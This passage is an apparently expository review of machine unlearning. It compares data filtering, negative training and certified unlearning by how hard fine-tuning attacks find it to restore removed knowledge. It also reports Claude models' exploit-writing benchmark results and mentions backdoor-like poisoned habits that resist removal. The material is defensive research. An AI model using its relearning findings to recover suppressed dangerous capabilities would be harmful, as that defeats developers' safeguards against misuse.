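Of these models, the filtered one is closest to a model that never saw medicine, yet it was the easiest to teach. It already knew English and a good deal of biology, and nothing in its training had discouraged it from predicting medical text. The DETER model had trained on medical documents, though only as examples of what not to predict, and it was much harder to teach. The absence of a capability and the amount of data or compute needed to bring it back to a stated level are therefore different properties, and a developer can improve one without the other.

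The better choice depends on the developer's purpose. Someone who asks a company to delete their medical record wants it to be absent, and training against the record could itself leave a trace. DETER doesn't meet the exact definition of unlearning, because its weights depend on the documents it was supposed to forget. But a developer who wants to prevent misuse may care more about how hard the documents are to relearn, and on that measure DETER did better than a model that had never seen them.

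Even for preventing misuse, it helps if information is missing from the weights, because an attacker then has to find it elsewhere. If training has only made the subject hard to learn, there may be a way around the obstacle. Glarou and Jaggi searched for the fastest learning rate and schedule, but they didn't test every kind of attack. They also found that some obstacles are superficial. When the ordinary and negative training steps shared the optimiser's running averages, which set the size and direction of each update, the model looked far worse at medicine, but nearly all of the extra damage disappeared within the first few steps of fine-tuning.

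### Why the token counts are not comparable

Undoing a document filter took 92 million tokens in the Wikipedia experiment and 0.10 million in the DETER experiment. Most of this 920-fold difference probably comes from the level of performance each attacker had to reach, rather than from the quality of the filters.

The unfiltered Wikipedia model had trained on about 137 million tokens of biology articles (3.7% of 3.7 billion). To match it on the same kind of articles, the attacker needed about two-thirds as much biology data. In the DETER experiment, the unfiltered model had learned medicine from educational web pages, but the test used PubMed papers. An attacker who fine-tunes on PubMed also learns the style and vocabulary of those papers, and so could match the unfiltered model's score while knowing less medicine. Step size also affects the comparison, because each step in the Wikipedia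 experiment used 260,000 biology tokens, more than twice the total that undid document filtering in the largest DETER comparison.

The 305 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance* are the length of the attack, while the other two counts are the amount needed to restore the knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues also scored answers to questions, whereas the other two counts depend on how well a model predicts text.

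Even the ranking of methods can change with the set-up. Rathi and Radford, and separately Shilov and colleagues, used RMU instead of filtering and found it easier to undo than filtering. In the DETER experiment, Glarou and Jaggi applied RMU to a model that was already filtered, and the combination was slightly harder to undo than filtering alone.

### Claude models without cyber training

The largest models in these experiments have a few billion weights, and most of the target subjects are harmless. Anthropic has tried to limit a dangerous skill in a much more capable model, Claude Opus 4.7. When it launched the model in April 2026, it said it had "experimented with efforts to differentially reduce" the model's cyber capabilities during training. The effect seems to have been small. On CyberGym, which tests whether a model can reproduce known software vulnerabilities, Opus 4.7 scored 73.1%,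 compared with 73.8% for its predecessor. But its other programming skills had improved, so the score might have risen without these efforts.

Anthropic deliberately avoided training Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, on cyber tasks. It had done the same with Opus 4.8, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5*. Avoiding training on these tasks is a narrower measure than filtering out all text about computer security. The table compares the two models with Mythos 5, using results from Anthropic's system card for Opus 5. Anthropic ran these tests with the models' safeguards off.

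| Test | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-source software: targets where the model found a flaw | 38.5% | 79.4% | 80% |
| Open-source software: complete exploits | 0 | 4 | 13 |
| Firefox browser: attempts that gave a working exploit | 8.8% | 52.4% | 88.4% |
| Chrome's JavaScript engine: complete exploits | 2 | 99 | 132 |
| Simulated multi-stage attacks solved | 24.4% | 33.7% | 47.0% |

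Opus 5 was almost as good as Mythos 5 at finding software flaws but much worse at exploiting them. Finding a flaw is close to ordinary debugging, so a model that learns to program well will probably learn to do it too. Finding flaws is a derived capability, a general skill that goes beyond the content of the data that helped produce it. A filter for texts about hacking could easily miss that data.

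Avoiding cyber training may have held back Opus 5's ability to write exploits, but the comparison with Mythos 5 can't prove it. Mythos 5 may also be better at exploits because it is a stronger model in other ways. Separating the two explanations would require a second version of Opus 5 with cyber training added. The comparison with Opus 4.8 better shows the limits of this approach. Anthropic avoided cyber training for both models, yet working Firefox exploits rose from 22 with Opus 4.8 to 131 with Opus 5 in 250 attempts. Anthropic attributes the improvement to Opus 5's greater general ability.

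The gap with Mythos 5 also nearly disappeared when the UK's AI Security Institute tested an early version of Opus 5 on complete attacks against simulated networks. The model took over a simulated company network in 8 out of 10 attempts, and the institute judged it about as capable as Mythos 5 at attacking small, weakly defended networks once it had access. These networks contained outdated software, configuration errors and reused passwords, so attackers would have less need to write new exploits. Anthropic added classifiers that block exploit writing and penetration testing (trial attacks on a system to find its weaknesses), rather than relying on the missing training to make Opus 5 safe. In Anthropic's own apps, Opus 4.8 answers the flagged requests by default.

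## Formal guarantees for deleting data from a trained model

Tests on a finished model can only show that a deletion failed. If the model passes, someone may still find a stronger attack later. Certified unlearning replaces the tests with a proof that the model is statistically close to one retrained without the deleted data. The proofs cover the deletion of chosen training records, and so far they work best for models much simpler than a language model.

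### What a certificate promises

Exact unlearning requires the unlearned model and the retrained reference to have the same probability distribution. (ε, δ)-unlearning lets them differ by the kind of margin that differential privacy allows. For every set E of possible weights,

P(U(A(D), F) ∈ E) ≤ e^ε × P(A(D − F) ∈ E) + δ,

and the same must be true with the two probabilities swapped. If ε and δ are both zero, the unlearning is exact. Suppose ε is 1 and δ is negligible, and someone thinks it equally likely that a company unlearned certain records or never had them. After studying the weights, that person can be at most 73% sure which is true.

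*Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models* (Guo, Goldstein and colleagues, 2019) uses this definition and explains how it differs from differential privacy. Differential privacy limits the effect of every record in advance, whereas certified unlearning protects only the forget set, and only after a request. The unlearning algorithm also has access to those records while it removes them. A model trained with differential privacy needs no further change when one person asks for deletion, since that person's record never had much effect. But a model can make deletion easy without being private. A nearest-neighbour classifier, which labels a new picture by finding the most similar one in its stored training data, has no privacy at all, yet deleting a picture from it is trivial.

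Some later definitions compare the unlearned model with a retrained model that has gone through the same unlearning procedure with nothing to delete. This makes proofs easier, but a company could meet these definitions by replacing both models with random numbers, so a certificate doesn't show that the model still works. The certificate also covers only the new model, so someone who kept the old version can compare the two. The attack that recovered a deleted person's income from two regression lines did this, and it worked against perfect retraining.

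### Retraining only part of the system

*Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2019) introduces SISA (sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated) training, which reduces the computation needed to retrain after a deletion. It divides the training data into shards and trains a model on each one independently. To answer a question, the system runs it through all the models and combines their outputs. Each model trains on its shard in slices, and the system saves the weights before adding each new slice. When someone asks for a record to be deleted, the company finds the shard that contains it, restores the weights saved before the record's slice was added, and retrains from there without the record.

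With 20 equal shards, one deletion request requires at most a twentieth of the computation of full retraining. But if 100 people chosen at random request deletion at once, their records will probably be in all 20 shards, and the only way to reduce the work is to restart training from the saved weights.

*An Introduction to Machine Unlearning* (2022) classes SISA as exact, but Sekhari, Acharya and colleagues (2021), in *Remember What You Want to Forget*, argue that it was designed for a weaker standard, which a model meets if retraining could have produced it, however unlikely that was. For language models the main problem is practical, because a company would have to store many sets of weights and run every model for each answer (Al Mahmud, Jebreel and colleagues, 2025, *DP2Unlearning*). Using more shards reduces the retraining needed for each deletion, but each model then learns from less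 text and the combined answers get worse.

### Subtracting a record's effect

For simpler models, a company can calculate what a record contributed and take it out. Ordinary training stops at the weights where the gradients of all the records add up to zero. Without one of the records they no longer do, and Guo and colleagues correct the weights with a single step of Newton's method:

w⁻ = w* + H⁻¹Δ.

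Here w* is the original weights, Δ is the deleted record's gradient, and H is the matrix that describes how the gradient of the remaining data changes with the weights.

In the earlier example of three people's incomes, the fitted line was income = 2.5 + 0.25 × years, with income in units of 10,000. The person to be deleted has 4 years of training and an income of 3. The line predicts 3.5, which is 0.5 too high, so Δ = 0.5 × (1, 4) = (0.5, 2). The other two people have 0 and 2 years of training, so H has the rows (2, 2) and (2, 4). Solving for the step gives (−0.5, 0.75), and the new line is income = 2 + 1 × years. Refitting the line without that person gave the same result.

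The step is exact here because squared error has the same curvature everywhere. In logistic regression, which predicts the probability of a yes-or-no answer, the curvature varies, so the step is slightly off. Even a tiny error can reveal that a record was in the training data. Suppose a weight is zero unless the training data included one particular record. An unlearning method that reduces the weight to 0.001 gets very close to the retrained reference, but anyone who looks at the weight can tell that the record was there.

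Guo and colleagues hide the error by drawing a random vector b before the original training and adding b·w to the training loss. If the gradient after a deletion is u instead of zero, the weights w are exactly what perfect retraining would have produced with the random vector b − u. As long as b and b − u were almost equally likely, nobody can tell from the weights which one the company drew. The errors add up over many deletions, so the algorithm keeps a running total and retrains from scratch when the total reaches a limit.

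One test used classifiers trained on a million images to recognise ten kinds of scene. Allowing for more than 10,000 deletions with ε = 1 reduced accuracy from 88.6% to 83.3%. Each deletion took about half a second, compared with about two minutes for training. In another test, on handwritten digits, oddly shaped examples were the hardest to remove because the model had relied more on their details. The census attack also revealed most about people who differed from their neighbours.

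But the guarantee in the scene test covered only the system's last layer. The layers below it came from a network trained on a billion Instagram images, which Guo and colleagues treated as public data that nobody would ask to delete. Their method doesn't work on that network because it requires a convex loss, one shaped like a single bowl, and a neural network's loss has many separate low points.

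### How many records a model can lose

Sekhari and colleagues define deletion capacity as the largest number of records a company can delete, with a certificate, before the model's expected error on new data exceeds the best possible by more than 0.01. With n records and d weights, and leaving out constants and minor factors, they found

- about n/√d for methods that rely on differential privacy alone
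- at least n/d^(1/4) for their own unlearning method, if the loss is convex.

For a model with 10,000 weights trained on a million records, that is 10,000 deletions compared with 100,000. In *Tight Bounds for Machine Unlearning via Differential Privacy*, Huang and Canonne (2023) later determined how many deletions differential privacy allows.

The advantage comes from using the records to be deleted. Deleting m of the n records can move the best weights by roughly m/n, and a differentially private method has to hide all of that movement. The method of Sekhari and colleagues first makes a Newton-style correction, which leaves an error of only about (m/n)², and then adds enough noise to hide that error. Noise added to d weights totals about √d times the noise in each weight. To keep the total small, the differentially private method needs √d × m/n to be small, and the unlearning method needs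 the same of √d × (m/n)². Solving each condition for m gives the two limits.

To make the correction, the company must keep a d × d table of curvatures, where d is the number of weights, and must still have the records it is asked to delete. The table has a manageable 100 million entries for a model with 10,000 weights, but it would have a billion billion entries for a language model with a billion weights.

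No method can delete an unlimited share of the data and keep the model accurate, because people who ask for deletion may differ from those who don't. Suppose 100 people answer a yes-or-no question, 50 say yes, and 20 of the people who said yes later ask for deletion. Perfect unlearning changes the estimate from 50% to 37.5%, which is the exact share among the remaining 80 people but a worse estimate for the population.

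### Adding noise to a neural network

Koloskova, Allouah and colleagues (2025), in *Certified Unlearning for Neural Networks*, give a method that works for any loss, convex or not. It begins by clipping the original weights, which means shrinking them all in proportion if their overall length exceeds a limit C₀. It then fine-tunes on the retained data, clipping each gradient to a length of at most C₁ and adding random noise at every step:

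xₜ₊₁ = xₜ − γ(clip(gₜ) + λxₜ) + noise.

Here xₜ denotes the weights after t steps, gₜ is the gradient on retained data, γ is the step size, and λ sets how strongly each step shrinks the weights towards zero. Once there is enough noise for the certificate to hold, ordinary fine-tuning repairs the model.

The proof compares this run with an imaginary one that starts from the retrained reference. Take the case without shrinkage (λ = 0). After clipping, the two starting points are at most 2C₀ apart. Each gradient step moves either model by at most γC₁, so the gap can grow by at most 2γC₁ per step, and the noise has to hide a gap of known size. Over T steps, it is enough for the noise in each weight to have variance

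σ² = 9 log(1/δ) × (C₀ + γC₁T)² / (ε²T).

Earlier proofs for neural networks bounded the gap by assuming that the loss was smooth, meaning its gradient can change only at a limited rate. Many ordinary networks don't have a smooth loss, and for those that do, that limit is usually too hard to calculate. Clipping makes the assumption unnecessary because it limits the size of each step whatever the shape of the loss.

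Koloskova and colleagues tested the method on networks with about 4,000 and 20,000 weights, deleting a random tenth of the training images with ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001. The larger network sorted small photographs from the CIFAR-10 collection into ten classes. The table shows how many passes through the data it took to reach a given accuracy.

| Accuracy | Retraining from scratch | Noise added once, then fine-tuning | Noisy fine-tuning |
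|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| 40% | 18 | 12 | 10 |
| 50% | 30 | 25 | 23 |

These accuracies are low, and the method saves eight of 18 passes at 40% accuracy but only seven of 30 at 50%. It reached 85% when Koloskova and colleagues certified only the last few layers of a larger network trained on public images, but it was then only 10% faster than retraining those layers.

The process may also leave little of the original model. In one run with the 20,000-weight network, γ was 0.01 and λ was 50, so each step halved the existing weights before adding noise. After 30 steps, the original weights had shrunk to about a billionth of their size, far smaller than the added noise. Koloskova and colleagues think the network kept useful information, because it then learned faster than one retrained from scratch. A simpler explanation is that the noise was a good starting point for training.

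*Sequential Subspace Noise Injection Prevents Accuracy Collapse in Certified Unlearning* (Dolgova and Stich, 2026) gives a more general reason for doubt. The proof covers every starting point, including random weights, so noisy fine-tuning must give nearly the same results from a trained model as from a random one. If it reliably produced a good model faster than retraining, it would also be a faster way to train from scratch.

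They propose two changes. The first divides the weights into blocks and adds noise to one block at a time while the others stay frozen. With four blocks, the noise in any one step has half the total size, and the model is more stable. The second replaces the worst-case distance between the starting points with an estimate of the actual distance between the original model and the retrained reference. This avoids the problem of random starting points, but the certificate is then only as reliable as the estimate. They based the estimate on ten pairs of training runs, with one run in each pair using all the data and the other leaving some out. For a large language model, that would take far more computation than retraining once, although a company could reuse the estimate for similar requests.

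The changes helped considerably. With the earlier method, a small image model's accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 88% to below 20% and stayed there. In a test that deleted a whole class of images, the new method took under a minute and ended with 83.4% accuracy on test images, while retraining took 46 minutes and ended with 86.1%.

Dolgova and Stich tested networks with millions of weights, but only on images. The largest language models have hundreds of billions of weights, and the total size of the noise grows with the square root of the number of weights. The noise for a model with 200 billion weights would be about 3,000 times as large as for one with 20,000. Koloskova and colleagues list this growth as a limitation of their method.

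### Language models trained with differential privacy

A developer can also limit the effect of each piece of text on the model during training. In differentially private training, the developer clips each example's gradient and adds noise to the sum of the clipped gradients. In *VaultGemma*, Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues (2025) trained a Google model with a billion weights this way, with ε at most 2 and δ around one in ten billion. They averaged over roughly 518,000 examples at every step to keep the noise small relative to the signal.

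The guarantee protects one sequence of 1,024 tokens, or about 770 words, rather than a person or even a whole document. A long document fills several sequences, and the same document could enter the training data up to seven times, with each copy counted separately. For seven copies of a sequence, the group property raises ε from 2 to 14 and the limit on how much the odds can shift from a factor of about 7 to about 1.2 million.

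To test for memorisation, Sinha and colleagues gave VaultGemma the first 50 tokens of about a million training passages. It never reproduced the next 50, even approximately, whereas every earlier Gemma model they tested had reproduced some. But VaultGemma answered only 11% of the questions in a trivia test, compared with 40% for Gemma 3, a model of the same size trained without a privacy guarantee. Overall, it performed about as well as ordinary models from five years earlier.

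The loss is partly a direct result of the guarantee, since a fact that appears in only one document should have little effect on the model. In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) found that privately trained models replace such facts with false ones. They fine-tuned GPT-J, an older model with 6 billion weights, on Wikipedia articles, including new ones about AI. They then asked it to write articles on the AI topics and used another model to check the claims.

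| Training on the new articles | Claims judged correct |
|---|---|
| None | 32.9% |
| Private, ε = 8 | 31.6% |
| Private, ε = 16 | 33.8% |
| Ordinary | 37.7% |

At ε = 8, the model seems to have learned nothing useful about these topics. In further tests, privately trained models learned a fact only if it appeared several times. With stricter privacy, they failed to learn even facts that appeared more often.

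Al Mahmud and colleagues try to avoid this loss by using differential privacy only to train a base model. They keep a copy of the base model and fine-tune it on the original data to get the model that people use. When someone requests a deletion, they discard the fine-tuned model and fine-tune the base model again without the deleted records. Those records can then affect the new model only through the base model, where differential privacy limits their influence.

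They tested this on two language models, Phi-1.5B and Llama2-7B, using 4,000 questions and answers about invented authors. When 5% of the data was deleted with ε = 1, Llama2 scored 0.53 on a combined measure of usefulness, compared with 0.57 after retraining, with about half as much training. A statistical test could not distinguish its answers about the deleted authors from the retrained model's.

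Two things weaken the certificate. It covers only the questions about invented authors, because both models had already gone through ordinary pretraining. Also, differential privacy with ε = 1 protects a single record, but the experiments deleted between 40 and 400 records at once. For 40 records, the group property gives ε = 40, which allows the odds to shift by a factor of more than 10¹⁷. The method may well remove the data, but the evidence for this comes from the test results rather than the proof.

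### Why the weights can't prove a deletion

Even a valid proof applies to the procedure, not to a particular set of weights. Thudi et al. argued in 2021 that nobody can establish from the weights alone that unlearning took place. The definition compares how likely two procedures are to produce each set of weights, and either procedure could have produced a given set.

A company could also reach the same weights using different data. A training step depends only on the average gradient of a batch. Two records with gradients of 2 and 4 have the same effect as two with gradients of 1 and 5, so a dishonest company could train on the first pair and log the second. With billions of weights, an exact match is unlikely, but a near match might pass for rounding error. An auditor would therefore have to check how the company carried out the deletion, including its data and code.

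### Why the forget set is not enough

Most unlearning methods used on language models need much less computation than certified ones because they use little or none of the retained data. Pure gradient ascent and NPO need only the model and the forget set. Radić, Singhal and Sanyal (2026) show in *Why Forget-Only Unlearning Needs Memorization* that for some learning methods this isn't enough information to determine the correct result, because different datasets can produce the same model but require different results after the same deletion.

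The median is a simple example. The datasets {1, 5, 9} and {4, 5, 9} both have a median of 5. Deleting the 9 changes the first median to 3 and the second to 4.5. An algorithm that has only the old median and the deleted number can't determine the new median. Radić and colleagues conclude that a model designed for this kind of deletion may have to retain more information about its training data than an ordinary model does.

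The order of training causes a similar problem. *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* (Yu, He and colleagues, 2025) considers two models that learned from the same datasets in opposite orders and so have slightly different weights. Gradient ascent on the forget set increases this difference. For a model with one weight w that predicts y as wx, each step adds 2ηx(wx − y) to the weight, where η is the step size, so the difference between the two models is multiplied by 1 + 2ηx². With x = 1 and η = 0.05, it grows by 10% each step and is 117 times as large after 50 steps. After enough steps, the two models can't both be close to the same retrained reference.

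Yu and colleagues prove this for gradient ascent in linear regression with more weights than records. For language models they have only experiments, which support the same conclusion. They fine-tuned five models with 1 to 14 billion weights in four stages: following instructions, facts about invented authors, mathematics, and refusing unsafe requests. They varied only the position of the refusal stage, then tried to make the models unlearn it with gradient ascent, NPO and a variant of NPO. Since the other three stages always came in the same order, all versions of a model should have matched the same retrained reference.

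In the two largest models, the effect of unlearning on mathematics scores differed by more than 20 percentage points depending on the order of the stages. Unlearning was nearly always slowest when the refusal stage came last. With gradient ascent on an 8-billion-weight Llama model, the average log-probability of a refusal fell by 14.9 when that stage came first, but by only 2.9 when it came last.

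These results don't rule out methods that use retained data, such as noisy fine-tuning, or methods that prepare for deletion during training, such as SISA. A developer who knows the order of its own training stages could also account for that order. Someone who downloads a model's weights usually doesn't know the order, so they can't tell which version of the deletion problem they have.

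## Whether a formal guarantee can cover a capability

A certificate of unlearning concerns training data, while a developer who wants to prevent cyberattacks cares about what people can do with the model. The certificate is relevant to those uses because a proof about the weights also covers anything someone later does with them, including fine-tuning.

### How a deletion certificate limits an attacker

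Suppose a developer can prove that an unlearned model is (ε, δ)-close to the retrained reference. An attacker takes the weights and fine-tunes them on outside data, within some limit on data and computing. The attack succeeds if the model then reaches a set score on a test of the capability.

Imagine that the attacker makes every random choice in advance, such as the order of the training examples. From any given starting weights, the attack then either works or fails. Let E be the set of weights from which it works. The definition of (ε, δ)-unlearning applies to every set of weights, including this one, so

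P(attack works on the unlearned model) ≤ e^ε × P(attack works on the reference) + δ.

This holds whatever the random choices are, so it also holds on average. It holds for every attack within the budget, even one that trains on the forget set, so the best attack on the unlearned model has a success probability of at most e^ε times that of the best attack on the reference, plus δ.

The certificate limits failures in the same way as successes, and it works in both directions. With ε = 1 and a negligible δ, these are the possible success rates for a given attack:

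| Success rate on the reference | Lowest possible on the unlearned model | Highest possible on the unlearned model |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.4% | 2.7% |
| 10% | 3.7% | 27% |
| 40% | 15% | 78% |
| 90% | 73% | 96% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% |

The last row means that a certified model can't be reliably harder to retrain than the reference. In the DETER experiment, Glarou and Jaggi needed 20 times as much text to restore medical knowledge as they did with a model trained on filtered data. An attacker with an amount of text between the two would succeed against the filtered model and fail against the other. If that happened in every run, no value of ε could make the two models count as close, so the more resistant model couldn't be certified.

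The certificate also doesn't measure how resistant the reference is to tampering. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (Rosati, Carbo and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a reference with almost no resistance. A model has a single weight, a, for the dangerous task. Its input X is either 1 or −1, the right answer is X, and the model outputs aX. If training never changed this weight, it may still be at zero. The weights then contain no trace of the dangerous data, and the model outputs 0 for every input, which reveals nothing about the right answer. The loss is (a − 1)²/2, which has a gradient of −1 at a = 0. One training step of size 1 moves a to 1, and the model is then always right.

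They also dispute the evidence that filtering made the *Deep Ignorance* models hard to retrain. Some of a model's weights can be multiplied by a constant and others divided by it without changing any output, but this changes how quickly fine-tuning works. In a short attack, rescaling the weights this way let the filtered model do about as well on the training questions as the unfiltered one. The filtered model still scored a little lower on questions outside the attack's training set, and there were only three runs, so the result doesn't justify calling the original advantage an artefact. But the bound requires the reference's success rate under the best attack on it, which researchers may not have tried.

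The bound doesn't cover an attacker who kept the old weights. It also requires the model's weights to be close to the reference model's, since Lee and colleagues found that a model can match the reference's outputs almost exactly and still relearn a hidden skill much faster than the reference does.

### No agreed list of documents

A developer has to choose a forget set before using the bound. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) uses Spider-Man to show why this is difficult. Someone who wants an image generator to forget Spider-Man could delete every copyrighted picture of him, but this would miss photographs of people in Halloween costumes. Deleting everything about comic books, spiders, the colours red and blue, and the human form would probably work, but it would also destroy much else. The data don't determine where to stop. For a dangerous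 technique, the forget set might be anything from a few explicit manuals to most of chemistry.

A narrow choice of data to remove can leave the reference with the capability. Bogen and colleagues point to CommonCanvas, an image generator whose training data contained no copyrighted pictures of Mickey Mouse. Some personal photographs in the data happened to show him, and the model could still draw him. If the reference has a capability, an attack with a budget of zero succeeds every time, and a certified model must have the capability too. This could also happen with cybersecurity, since Claude Opus 5 became good at finding software flaws without deliberate training on cyber tasks. A developer could delete every text about hacking, prove the deletion, and release a model that finds flaws as well as before.

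A formal test might help a developer check whether edited documents still contain hints of a forbidden subject. Bissias, Bagdasarian and Levine (2026) propose one for images and text in *Contrastive Privacy*. The test compares each edited item with original and edited versions of reference items known to involve the subject. If the item is closer in meaning to a reference item's original than to its edited version, it may still reveal the subject. In a set of Enron emails about the company's chairman, Ken Lay, four commercial or open tools for removing personal details all left detectable links to him. One tool removed his name but left other facts that identified him. The test relies on a separate AI model to judge closeness in meaning, and in another experiment different models sometimes disagreed about which edits hid the most. It also examines only the documents, so it can't show what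 a model trained on them will learn.

### Why privacy for each record doesn't protect a subject

Differential privacy limits the effect of every record, so it seems to avoid the need for a list. The guarantee described in *VaultGemma* has an ε of at most 2 for each sequence of 1,024 tokens. Suppose a dangerous technique appears in 1,000 documents that each fill one sequence. By the group property, their combined exponent is 2 × 1,000 = 2,000, so the guarantee would allow them to raise the probability of an outcome by a factor of up to e^2,000, a number with 869 digits.

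The guarantee in fact fails much sooner, because δ grows too. VaultGemma's δ is 1.1 in ten billion. For a group of k sequences, it becomes

1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ × (e^(2k) − 1)/(e² − 1),

which is 0.46 for 12 sequences and 3.4 for 13. A probability can't exceed 1 anyway, so from 13 sequences on, about 10,000 words of text, the guarantee rules out nothing.

This calculation shows only that the guarantee would allow VaultGemma to learn a particular subject from 13 sequences, not that it did. Differential privacy is meant to let a model learn what many records have in common, and VaultGemma did learn a good deal of widely published knowledge. When Ramesh and colleagues had it write about AI topics without further training, on average 43% of its claims were correct, compared with 52% for the ordinary Gemma 3 of the same size. On science topics, the figures were 40% and 50%.

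A developer could try to strengthen the guarantee to cover any group of a million documents. Keeping ε at 2 for the whole group would require an ε of 0.000002 for each document. If each document filled one sequence, the group would make up less than 0.01% of the 13 trillion tokens in VaultGemma's dataset.

The guarantee has to cover any million documents because the training algorithm has no information about which million are dangerous, so it has to hide the effect of every possible million. Suppose a model can learn a small language, or an unusual programming language, only from a particular million documents, and would have a 1% chance of acquiring the skill without them. Training on them could raise that chance to at most e² × 1%, or about 7%, plus δ, so the model would very probably fail to learn the language. No algorithm can meet the guarantee and avoid this loss, because the guarantee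 itself sets the limit.

A certificate for one named set of a million documents limits only the effect of those documents, so the model can learn freely from the rest. For a language model, the easiest way to prove that limit may be to leave those documents out of training, which makes ε and δ zero. But the developer has to name the documents, so choosing the forget set is still difficult.

### Whether removing a capability is unlearning

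Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, argue that researchers have caused much of the confusion by using one word for different goals. They would reserve "machine unlearning" for making a model close to one retrained without a specified set of data. They would use "suppression" for lowering the probability of certain answers, "obfuscation" for scrambling activations, and "editing" for replacing one fact with another. They class trained refusals as alignment, and filters around a model as controls on the system, because filters leave the model's weights unchanged.

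Yoon, Jun and No mainly object that a paper may promise to remove the influence of data but measure only how often the model fails to answer. A model that refuses everything gets a perfect score on such a test, although a model retrained without that data would often give a partly correct answer. TOFU, a set of questions about invented authors, came with a retrained model for comparison, but some later papers used the questions without it. WMDP, a test of hazardous knowledge, never had one. They conclude that WMDP measures only suppression of a capability, though suppression may still be useful.

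The difference matters most for derived capabilities, the general skills that data help to produce. Suppose a company trains a model on mathematical solutions written by a competitor's AI without permission, and later has to make the model unlearn them. If the company tests only the problems in that dataset, a model that refuses to answer them will pass, even if it is still better at mathematics because of the solutions. Under the strict definition, that improvement must go too, unless the retrained reference would also have it. Yoon, Jun and No therefore want researchers to test the model on new problems of the same kind and compare its results with the reference's. If retraining is too expensive, the last version saved before the disputed data entered training may be a reasonable substitute for the reference.

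Another case is training data that an attacker has poisoned to give a model a hidden bad habit. Existing methods often fail to remove the habit even when the forget set contains every poisoned example. A certificate would have an advantage in both cases because it limits all the effects of the deleted data, so nobody has to guess which skills or habits the data produced.

The obvious reply is that safety depends on outcomes. If a model can help someone make a weapon, the public is no safer for knowing that the skill came from authorised textbooks. *Scalable and Robust LLM Unlearning by Correcting Responses with Retrieved Exclusions* (2025) also defines its goal by outcomes, without mentioning training data. For any query, the probability that the model reveals any listed piece of knowledge must stay below a small limit, while its other abilities remain about the same.

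Yoon, Jun and No accept that such goals are worthwhile. They also agree that a retrained model may be the wrong target, since it can invent false answers or still know the forbidden material from other sources. They argue that a developer who wants a different outcome should say so and choose a suitable baseline.

They are right, and the disagreement about safety is smaller than the one about vocabulary. The strict definition can conflict with what a safety team wants in two ways. If the reference model still has a dangerous skill, faithful unlearning preserves it. If the deleted documents also taught a useful skill, faithful unlearning may destroy it. But a definition based only on answers also has a serious weakness, because a hosted model with a perfect filter would satisfy it while keeping every dangerous skill.

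*SoK* (2025), a survey of the field, keeps "unlearning" as the general term and divides methods by whether they are intended to remove knowledge or suppress it. Yoon, Jun and No call that kind of compromise reasonable as long as the qualifier determines what counts as evidence, so an intention to remove knowledge would not be enough.

### Modules that a developer can leave out

A developer that decides in advance which data it might have to remove can confine their influence to a separate part of the model. *Forget the Data, Keep the Capability* (2026) does this for a retrieval model, which finds stored items that match a query. The model has a core and a removable branch. The core's starting weights, training data and random choices are independent of the data to be forgotten, as are any other models it learns from. Deleting the branch leaves a core that reveals no more about those data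 than a model trained without them.

The proof is simple and strong, since the core is a model that never learned from the data. But it applies only to a training run designed this way. Applying the technique to a finished model doesn't give the same guarantee, because the data have already influenced its weights. Starting from someone else's pretrained model could also break the guarantee, if that model was trained on the data. The developer must also keep the branch secret, since anyone who has both parts can recombine them.

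Selective gradient masking is similar but lacks this proof, because some knowledge of the target subject can leak into the remaining weights. Even with perfect separation, neither method would stop the core from learning a dangerous skill from data the developer chose to keep.

### Limits on what a model produces

Copyright law has inspired another kind of guarantee. In 2023, Nikhil Vyas, Sham Kakade and Boaz Barak proposed near access-freeness, which compares a model with a "safe" model that never saw a given work. For every prompt x and possible output y,

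P(model produces y given x) ≤ 2^k × P(safe model produces y given x).

A small k means that the model is hardly more likely than the safe one to reproduce the work.

One way to do this is to split the training data in half and train a model on each half. For every possible output, the combined system takes the smaller of the two models' probabilities, then scales the results so that they add up to 1. Suppose only one half contains a certain article. The model trained on that half has a 50% chance of reproducing the article, and the other model has a one in a billion chance. If the smaller probabilities add up to 0.4, the combined system has a 2.5 in a billion chance of reproducing it.

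*Blameless Users in a Clean Room* (Cohen, 2025) proves that limiting each answer to k bits of leaked training data doesn't prevent copying, because the leaks can add up across answers. Cohen constructs a model that meets the limit with k as small as one likes, yet lets a user recover the whole dataset by asking enough questions. Dinur and Nissim had earlier found the same weakness in databases that gave slightly wrong answers.

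If both halves of the data teach a dangerous capability, both models will have it, and taking the smaller probability won't remove it. To avoid this, the developer would have to put all the relevant documents into one half, which again requires a list of them. The guarantee also doesn't cover fine-tuning.

Cohen's alternative starts from the user. Imagine a "clean room" in which the model has never trained on a particular work or anything derived from it. If a user would copy the work there with a probability of at most β, the guarantee limits the probability of copying anything with the real model. Differential privacy can provide this when each copyrighted work influences at most one training item. If the training data draw on N copyrighted works, the limit is

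(e^ε × N + 1) × β + N × δ.

If ε is 2, there are 10,000 works, β is one in a billion and δ is negligible, the user's risk is at most about 1 in 13,500. The proof uses the same step as the proof of the bound on an attacker who fine-tunes an unlearned model.

Cohen thinks a suitable dataset of tens of thousands of items is feasible but expensive, and that one large enough for pretraining is not feasible. The condition is harder to meet for capabilities, because a skill usually depends on many items. The guarantee also protects careful users from copying by accident, whereas someone trying to build a weapon is seeking the forbidden result.

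### Erasing a concept from internal representations

Some proofs concern the lists of numbers a model uses to represent its inputs. Suppose a hiring system gives each applicant one of four codes. Women get 1 or 2, men get 3 or 4, and all four are equally common. To hide the applicant's sex, the system could replace 1 and 3 with A, and 2 and 4 with B. Nobody could then tell the applicant's sex from the new code. The original code carried two bits and the new one carries one, so the system lost only the bit that revealed sex.

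*Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) shows that no method can do better. Let X be the original representation, A the concept, and Z the representation after erasure. If Z reveals nothing about A, then

I(Z; X) ≤ H(X | A).

The left side is how much Z preserves of the original. The right side is how much uncertainty about X remains for someone who already knows A, which is one bit in this example.

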